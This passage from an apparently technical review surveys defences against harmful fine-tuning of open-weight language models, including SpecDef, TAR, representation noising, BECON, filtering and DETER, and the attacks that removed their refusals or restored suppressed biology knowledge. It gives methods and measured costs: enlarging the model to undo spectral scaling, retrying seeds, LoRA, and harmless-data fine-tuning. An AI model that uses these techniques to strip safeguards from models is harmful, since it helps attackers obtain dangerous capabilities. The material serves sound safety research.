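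| AdamW, harmful answers | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000,000 |
| AdamW with LoRA, GPT-OSS-20B | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10,000 |
| Sophia | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| AdaHessian | 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |
| Muon | 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |

Smaller multipliers can help the attacker. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, harmful fine-tuning of the undefended model took 293 steps to pass the threshold. With α = 10,000, the runs ended after 13 steps on average with a mean score of 61.7 per cent, and not all had collapsed. On GPT-OSS-20B, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average from 580 steps to 16 at the lowest learning rate, and again not every run collapsed. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this acceleration and say that SpecDef is intended only for multipliers large enough to cause collapse.

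The step formulas assume a learning rate of about 1/L, which falls as the defender raises the curvature. The experiments kept learning rates at 10⁻⁶ or above, and the runs collapsed because the steps were too long, so they did not measure how many steps an attacker needs at a stable rate. Rosati and colleagues argue that no stable rate is usable, because updates to many language models have no effect below about 10⁻⁶. On a smaller model they put this threshold at 10⁻⁷. The defence therefore relies more on an observed limit of current training software and number formats than on the formulas.

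SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, whatever the data. This can stop users from accidentally removing a model's refusals, but it also stops honest users from adapting the model.

### The limit theorem

In the same paper, Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value across the defended model's weight matrices from M to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times larger, without changing its outputs. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore restore normal training speed using resources that grow linearly with model size.

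For M = 1,000,000, doubling the model's size reduces the largest value to 1,000, and tripling it reduces it to 100. If training works normally when the largest value is at most T, the attacker needs to multiply the model's size by k = log M / log T. The defender can raise M from a million to a trillion without extra work, but this only doubles the k the attacker needs.

They tested the attack on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals disappear after 10 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. With every layer defended, undoing SpecDef required a model about 4 times larger at α = 100,000, 6 times larger at 1 million and 10 times larger at 10 million. In the last case, they report that the attack needs 9.30 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.63 and that each step takes 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, so 10 steps take 75 seconds.

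A second theorem assumes that inputs are bounded and that network components do not amplify their inputs much. Under those conditions, a defence that preserves the model's outputs can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and this attack can reverse those changes.

Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that any method that works by slowing harmful training is open to the same attack. The theorems support a narrower conclusion, because they cover only defences that leave the model's outputs unchanged. They don't cover filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which changes the outputs. Rosati and colleagues rely on earlier literature, not the theorems, to dismiss other ways to slow training, such as trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum.

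The SpecDef paper also describes its account of the limits as tight. Its theorem only gives one attack that works, so linear cost is an upper bound on resistance, and a less costly attack may exist. The paper argues that this is unlikely because quantization and simple rescaling ruined the defended models, though it also concedes that SpecDef does not hide its changes. The theorem shows what is enough to break the defense, which helps an attacker but not the defender.

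### Condition numbers

In the example with x and y, training was slow because the curvature in one direction was much greater than in the other. The condition number κ is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest, which is 10,000 in that example. For a strongly convex loss, whose curvature is everywhere above some positive minimum, gradient descent at a learning rate of 1/L satisfies

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

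after t steps. With κ = 10,000, the right-hand side takes 46,050 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial value. The attacker who starts at x = 1 still needs only one step, because this too is an upper bound.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this bound to define an immunized model. Their theory covers a linear feature extractor, which is a matrix θ that transforms the inputs. The attacker leaves θ alone and trains a new linear layer on top of it with a squared loss, a procedure called linear probing. The attacker's Hessian is then θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX and X holds the harmful inputs. The model is immunized if it meets three conditions:

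- The condition number for the harmful task is much larger with θ than on the raw inputs.
- The condition number for the benign task is no larger with θ than on the raw inputs.
- The model still performs well on the benign task.

Zheng and colleagues train θ with one penalty term for each of the first two conditions. They prove that a small enough gradient step on the harmful term alone raises the condition number of the matrix it acts on, if the smallest singular value is unique. The proof does not guarantee that training on all the terms together produces an immunized model.

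Whether immunization is possible depends on how the harmful inputs differ from the benign ones. Zheng and colleagues state that no θ can achieve both aims if the main directions of the two data sets coincide in the same order, but there are exceptions. Suppose the benign inputs give curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, and the harmful inputs give 2 and 1 in the same directions. A θ that shrinks the first direction tenfold divides its curvature by 100, so the benign curvatures become 1 and 1 and the harmful ones 0.02 and 1. The benign condition number falls from 100 to 1, and the harmful one rises from 2 to 50. Immunization is impossible when the harmful curvatures are proportional to the benign ones, because the two condition numbers are then equal for every θ.

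The matrix K contains only inputs, so a set of harmful requests has the same condition number whether the answers are refusals or instructions. The defence would slow someone who trains the model to refuse those requests just as much as someone who trains it to answer them.

In the linear setting, meeting the definition is also weak evidence of resistance. The definition compares probing the immunized features with probing the raw inputs, and the attacker can do either. The easiest attack is therefore no harder than it was before immunization. This objection is weaker for a deep network, where working from raw inputs means training from scratch. Zheng and colleagues report that their method also worked on two kinds of deep image classifier, though they have no theory for these.

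### Plateaus

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make the same objection to the upper bound and derive a lower one. They assume a strongly convex loss and gradient descent on the full data set at a fixed, stable learning rate η. Let G_t be the amount by which the loss can still fall after t steps, and g_i the gradient at step i. For κ above 2 and all but the smallest learning rates, they prove

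G_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t+1)) · G₀ − c · Σ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t−i)) ‖g_i‖²

where c is slightly below η when κ is large. They conclude that a defender needs both a large condition number and small harmful gradients, so the released model should sit on a plateau of the harmful loss.

The printed sum starts at i = 1, but the recursion in the proof starts at i = 0, and the bound is false without that first gradient. In the example with x and y, the printed bound would imply that the attacker who starts at x = 1 has made almost no progress after one step, when the attack is already complete.

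The proof begins with a simpler and, for a single step, stronger inequality. On a convex loss, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at most η‖g‖². The condition number enters only when the proof replaces part of this gradient term with something larger, which weakens the bound. At a stable learning rate, the gradient on a convex loss also never grows from one step to the next. An attacker who wants the loss to fall by D therefore needs at least

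D / (η‖g₀‖²)

steps, where g₀ is the gradient at the released parameters. Unlike the earlier formulas, this is a floor for one particular loss, and a defender can compute it before release. For the attacker who starts at y = 1, it gives 4,950 steps, compared with the 23,025 actually needed. For the attacker who starts at x = 1, it gives less than one step, which is also correct.

The condition number still matters indirectly. On a strongly convex loss, the amount the loss can still fall, G₀, is at most the squared length of the gradient, ‖g₀‖², divided by twice the smallest curvature. If the loss can still fall by 5 and the gradient has length 0.01, the smallest curvature must be 0.00001 or less. Nguyen and colleagues use the same inequality to explain why a model on a plateau need not be close to a harmful solution.

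This floor depends on assumptions that an attacker can break. AdamW divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so making every gradient a hundred times smaller hardly changes the updates. The floor therefore does not apply to AdamW, which Nguyen and colleagues use in their own experiments. The loss of a neural network is also not convex, so the gradient can grow once training leaves the plateau, as it does in the two-parameter example of Springer and colleagues.

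In the refusal example, the loss on a harmful answer changes steeply with the refusal logit, so the loss can have a plateau in parameter space only if small parameter changes there hardly move that logit.

Their method, BECON, adds loss terms for both aims to refusal training. The plateau term penalises the drop in harmful loss after one short step along the harmful gradient. The other terms estimate the condition number, which nobody can compute exactly for a large model, from the largest and smallest gradients among small groups of harmful examples. The main experiments split each batch of 16 into four groups, so the estimate covers at most four directions out of millions. One of these terms also enlarges a harmful gradient, which partly works against the plateau.

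In a provider-run test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics at a poison ratio of 0.2. Without the defence, 23.9 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. The condition-number terms alone reduced this to 20.1 per cent, the plateau term alone to 10.4 and both together to 3.7. An adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method did slightly worse than no defence, at 27.8 per cent.

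When the weights were released and the fine-tuning data was all harmful, BECON's rate rose from 1.0 per cent after 5 epochs to 50.2 per cent after 50. The comparison includes other defences but no undefended model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and they do not claim a guarantee against every attack.

### A lower bound over all attacks

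Each of these step bounds assumes that the attacker uses a particular optimizer. A proof of resistance also has to cover attackers who switch optimizers, rescale the weights first or do no training at all.

Taken literally, the minimum compute over all attacks is almost zero for any single model, because some setting of the weights removes its refusals and an attack can write those weights into the file without any training. This attack exists mathematically even if nobody knows the weights. It becomes practical once somebody publishes an unlocked version, because everyone else can then download it.

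Cryptographers have the same problem when they define security for a single fixed function. They avoid it by proving statements about a key drawn at random after the attacker's method is fixed. A developer could similarly choose part of the defence at random and try to prove that no attack below a given cost breaks more than a small share of the possible resulting models. SpecDef chooses layers at random, but the choice is not secret, because anyone with the weights can see which layers changed.

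Another approach is to limit the information that the attacker starts with. If the weights contain nothing about a set of facts, the attacker has to supply them. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a million bits of independent facts need at least about 67,000 tokens of data, whatever optimizer the attacker uses. This lower bound is small, applies to data rather than computation, and fails if the model can infer the facts from what it already knows. The argument gives almost no lower bound for refusals, because a model that refuses to answer usually still has the answer.

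A proof from computational hardness would show that finding unlocked weights is at least as hard as a problem nobody can solve in a reasonable time. The NP-hardness theorem of Knoblauch and colleagues does not help here, because it concerns the worst case and a particular model may be an easy case. Cryptographic assumptions are better suited because they concern randomly drawn cases. Rosati and colleagues suggest functional encryption as a direction for future work. It lets the holder of a key compute one chosen function of encrypted data and learn nothing else about it, so a developer could in principle release weights that run only as the refusing model.

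This approach has limits. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can turn every program into a black box that reveals only its outputs, although this does not rule out protecting particular programs. Neither this approach nor SpecDef prevents an attacker from distilling the protected model by training a separate one on its answers. If the weights can run only as the refusing model, honest users cannot fine-tune them, and fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to release weights.

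## Measured cost of removing safeguards from released models

No one has yet proved a useful lower bound on how much training it takes to remove a released model's refusals, so the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers attack a defended model and report how much training they needed. Since 2024, better attacks have repeatedly lowered that figure.

### Two defences from 2024

Two defences published in 2024 came with explicit claims about how much fine-tuning they could withstand. *Representation Noising* trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer, which should leave later training with nothing useful to build on. The paper reports that a treated Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. It acknowledges that high learning rates could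 break the defence.

Tamper attack resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, mainly suppresses knowledge. The developer first scrambles the model's activations on text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. The developer then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the starting weights so that the attack recovers as little knowledge as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues tried 28 variants of fine-tuning and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a public set of questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

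### How small changes overturned the claims

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on the models that both groups had released. They changed small details but used only fine-tuning, the kind of attack that both groups claim their defences resist.

| Change to the test | Representation noising | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with different random seeds | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | In all three attacks, the best run scored above 60% on biology questions |
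| Widely used training software | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more reliably |
| More gradual start to training | – | Attacks consistently recovered most of the knowledge |
| Different prompt format, no training | – | The first released version scored above 45% instead of 25% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless or unrelated data | Harmful answers largely returned after 100 examples | Knowledge largely returned |

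Changing the random seed made a difference because the original test of representation noising presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. The published figures for both defences fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate, but they came from attacks that happened to go badly. An attacker can discard bad runs. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of five runs will succeed 87 per cent of the time.

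TAR may have seemed to work because the failed attacks started too abruptly. Their gradients were enormous during the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates broke the model and that smaller first steps avoided the problem. The spectral defence deliberately relies on a similar instability.

The TAR paper's main table also hid weaknesses by averaging over all 28 biology attacks, 20 of which used the same text with different settings. But resistance depends on the easiest successful attack, and the paper itself reported that LoRA largely undid the defence.

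The last row of the table is the most informative because training on data that contains nothing about a subject can't teach that subject. If such training restores the model's knowledge, the knowledge was still in the weights. For representation noising, either 100 "obedience" examples of the 2023 kind or 100 ordinary instructions were enough to restore it. For TAR, the unrelated data was the text its developers had used to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge. Both defences had made harmful abilities harder to reach without removing them.

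A revised version of TAR no longer scored higher when the prompt format changed, but Qi and colleagues found that it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and did noticeably worse than the original model on a wider range of tasks.

### Defences that assume a limited attacker

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, by what the developer trains the model to withstand. They found four templates, although some methods combine two.

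| What the developer trains against | Examples | Where the protection may end |
|---|---|---|
| Limited disturbances to weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | Larger changes |
| Useful activations on harmful text | Representation noising | Activations that later training creates |
| A short simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP | Longer attacks |
| Harmful training that leaves ordinary ability intact | SEAM, SDD | Weights at which the two no longer conflict |

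In Booster, at each step of safety training, the developer simulates one harmful fine-tuning step of fixed length α and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss. To first order, that fall is α times the length of the harmful gradient, so the penalty shrinks the gradient, but only near the released weights. The plateau defence has the same limitation.

CTRAP and SEAM instead try to make the attacker's model useless. With CTRAP, the developer simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue. SEAM makes the harmful gradient g_h point in the opposite direction to the gradient g_b on ordinary tasks. A small attack step of size η then changes the ordinary loss by

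−η · (g_b · g_h)

which is positive when the two gradients oppose each other, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets more harmful.

An attacker who wants to keep those abilities could treat them as the old task and use projection to remove the part of the harmful-task gradient that conflicts with the old-task gradient. If the cosine between the two gradients is −0.9, projection leaves 19 per cent of the original first-order progress on the harmful loss (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), so the attack would need about five times as many small steps. At a cosine of −1, projection would leave no progress. The strength of this defence therefore depends on how nearly opposite the gradients are and how long they stay that way.

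Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates assume a finite attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection after release. This does not prove that every such defence must fail against an attack with a practical amount of computation, since a developer could train against larger changes or longer attacks. However, simulating 100 attack steps at every training step multiplies the developer's gradient computations by roughly 100, whereas the attacker performs those 100 steps only once.

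### Seventy-two defended runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested the prediction on six defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method that they adapted to remove harmful answers. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β, then attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the four undefended models in the same way. Each attack used LoRA to fine-tune the model for three epochs on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails.

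A judge model scored the answers to 1,000 other harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful each answer was. Tracking this score and the model's general ability throughout each run gives a cost curve instead of a single result. One full run would cost at most about $5, based on the six-operations rule and the GPU speed of the biology attack described earlier.

In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, with harmfulness rising by 0.372 on average (range 0.022 to 0.520). This is a weak test, because a defence that prevented most of the damage would still count as eroded. Comparison with undefended models gives stronger evidence: on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. In most defended runs, harmfulness also climbed during the first epoch, after about as much training as in the undefended model,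 so the defences often did little to delay the damage.

Results for the other models varied more. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate, with ability measured as average accuracy on four standard tests.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness, release → end | Ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
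| Qwen3 with VAA | Peak of 0.363, end at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Llama-2 made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP, which aims to destroy the model's abilities during an attack, lowered its score by only about seven points. With VAA, Qwen3's accuracy on four-option questions fell to about chance, which an attacker would count as a failure.

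VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, since harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at all three learning rates. The developer first runs a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets, then emphasizes those examples while training under small disturbances to the weights. But before any attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 for ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. A less able model tends to give less useful answers to harmful requests, so the low harmfulness scores may partly reflect this lost ability, which would also affect honest users.

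Each run used a single random seed, so the study may understate what an attacker could do by trying several. The attacker also made no effort to preserve the model's abilities, since the harmful data contained no ordinary examples, and this favours defences that aim to destroy those abilities. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings of four defences using the same ability questions they report results on. They did not test representation noising, TAR or SEAM, and they caution that VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

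### Steps needed to recover knowledge

Rosati and colleagues compared earlier defences by how many training steps it took to restore suppressed biology knowledge. They trained each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. As in the tests of SpecDef, a run ended when the model scored above 60 per cent, collapsed, or reached 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three seeds. RMU pushes a trained model's activations on a dangerous subject towards a random vector.

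| Model | Score before attack | Steps at rate 10⁻⁶ | At 10⁻⁵ | At 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| Representation noising | 32.5% | Not reached | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues | 40.8% | Not run | Not reached | 126 |

At the highest learning rate, the attack on TAR needed 66 steps, or about 400 questions at six per step. That is 6.6 times as many steps as for the undefended model, but still very little training. At the lowest rate, the model scored just 30.7 per cent after 510 steps, so testing only that rate would have made TAR look very effective.

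Even this ratio is hard to interpret. The undefended model started at 48.2 per cent and needed about 12 more points to pass the threshold, whereas TAR's model needed 31, so some of TAR's extra steps reflect its lower starting score. The threshold is also above the undefended model's score at release, so the experiment measures how fast a model learns the benchmark as well as how fast it recovers old knowledge.

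### Why filtering looks strong in one test and weak in another

Filtering instead keeps the dangerous subject out of the weights from the start. O'Brien and colleagues selected documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the stronger version they removed all of them, about 8 per cent of the main pretraining set. In the weaker version a classifier returned some of them to a later training stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

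Three experiments on filtered models measured different things. One reported substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of attack. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model exceeded 60 per cent after 126 steps. Glarou and Jaggi tested filtering in medicine, and their filtered model of 1 billion parameters caught up after 0.10 million tokens.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
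|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's data | Biology papers | Questions from the benchmark | Medical papers |
| Learning rate | One, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Several | The best for each model |
| Test | Biology questions without shortcuts | Other questions from the benchmark | Prediction of other medical papers |
| Success threshold | None fixed | Above 60% correct | Loss equal to an unfiltered model's |

The attacker's data probably accounts for much of the gap. In 126 steps, the filtered model was trained on at most 756 benchmark questions. If each was 100 tokens long, that is about 76,000 tokens, roughly 1/4,000 of the text in the biology attack. Benchmark questions teach the exact format of the test and may cover the same facts as the held-out questions, while scientific papers contain a great deal that the test doesn't cover.

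The studies also used different test questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. They therefore tested their models on the other 868 questions, and on a version in which the model never sees the options together. Rosati and colleagues used all the questions in their comparison.

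By a rough calculation, these shortcuts could explain at most about 15 of the 21 points that the strongly filtered model gained in 126 steps. Before any attack, the model answered 34.7 per cent of the 868 harder questions correctly. If training taught it to answer all 405 easy questions and nothing else, its overall score would be about 55 per cent. A model is unlikely to learn every shortcut, and some of the gain must have come from elsewhere.

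O'Brien and colleagues checked whether filtered models scored low only because they were unused to multiple-choice tests. Training one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects raised its score on the harder questions by only 2 points, so the low score before the attack seems to reflect missing knowledge. The check used only questions without shortcuts, so it does not rule out shortcuts as a cause of the rise after the attack.

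The learning rate matters too. At 10⁻⁵ the filtered model had reached only 47.6 per cent after 510 steps, whereas at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it needed 126 steps. The 305-million-token attack used only one learning rate, which was between these two. O'Brien and colleagues also plotted the average of four runs instead of the best one. In a separate experiment, a more gradual start stabilised their attacks and slightly improved them, much as it had for TAR. The 10,000-step result therefore shows that filtering withstood one long attack, but a search over settings might have found a faster one.

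The success threshold works in the other direction. The unfiltered version of O'Brien's model scored only 52.8 per cent at release, so an attacker could match it without reaching the 60 per cent that Rosati and colleagues required. Their table has no row for this unfiltered model, and the undefended Llama is a different and more knowledgeable model, so the table can't show how many of the 126 steps were due to filtering.

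The strongest evidence for filtering comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, biology scores did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on the dangerous subject. TAR and representation noising had also failed this kind of test. The filtered models held up because they largely lacked the knowledge, so an attacker has to supply the missing facts. However, a small set of benchmark questions may be enough to raise a benchmark score.

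### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

DETER adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi take one step that raises the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers their attack needs at four model sizes.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering alone |
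|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, while RMU stayed close to filtering at every size. If the trend continued, suppression would be much more useful for large models than these small experiments suggest. But the experiments covered only four sizes, with one pretraining seed each, and the largest model used a weaker suppression setting than the others.

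A model's loss on suppressed material before an attack was a poor guide to its resistance. At the largest size, RMU raised the loss on medical questions by 4.69 and DETER by 4.09, but the attacker needed about 14 times as many tokens against DETER. In another experiment, sharing the optimizer's running averages between ordinary and suppression steps raised the smallest model's loss on medical papers by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few attack steps, and the two versions had almost identical final resistance. Sharing the averages also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology, a subject the developers wanted to keep.

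The 20-fold advantage applies to predicting medical papers. On medical exam questions, the largest DETER model did worse than the filtered one throughout the attack, but by the end it did no worse than a model with token-level filtering. Every method eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss on papers, which for DETER took 0.01 per cent as many tokens as pretraining.

### Attacks other than fine-tuning

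An attacker who holds the weights can also edit them directly. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that removed refusals by deleting some neurons or small components of the weight matrices. The claims for representation noising and TAR covered only fine-tuning, so even if they had held fully, direct edits might still have worked.

Another method adds a disturbance to the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues optimised these disturbances on 32 questions. The attack was surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it did not work when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it led the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

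Adding circuit breaking to filtered models largely stopped them from using dangerous information in the prompt. It also made them more resistant to perturbed activations and to prompts that contain example answers. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant passage in the prompt.

### A developer's own worst-case test

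A developer can also assume that safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model would then be. In OpenAI's 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the company's open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They reported that the fine-tuned models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

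This kind of test measures what the attacker ends up with, so it does not depend on any claim of resistance. Its conclusion holds only if the developer's attack is about as good as the best one outsiders will find, and later methods could make the same weights more capable. The test also provides little information about the resources an attack requires. O'Brien and colleagues note that the study reported extensive fine-tuning but gave no figures for examples, batch size or steps, so outsiders cannot work out how large an attacker budget it covered.
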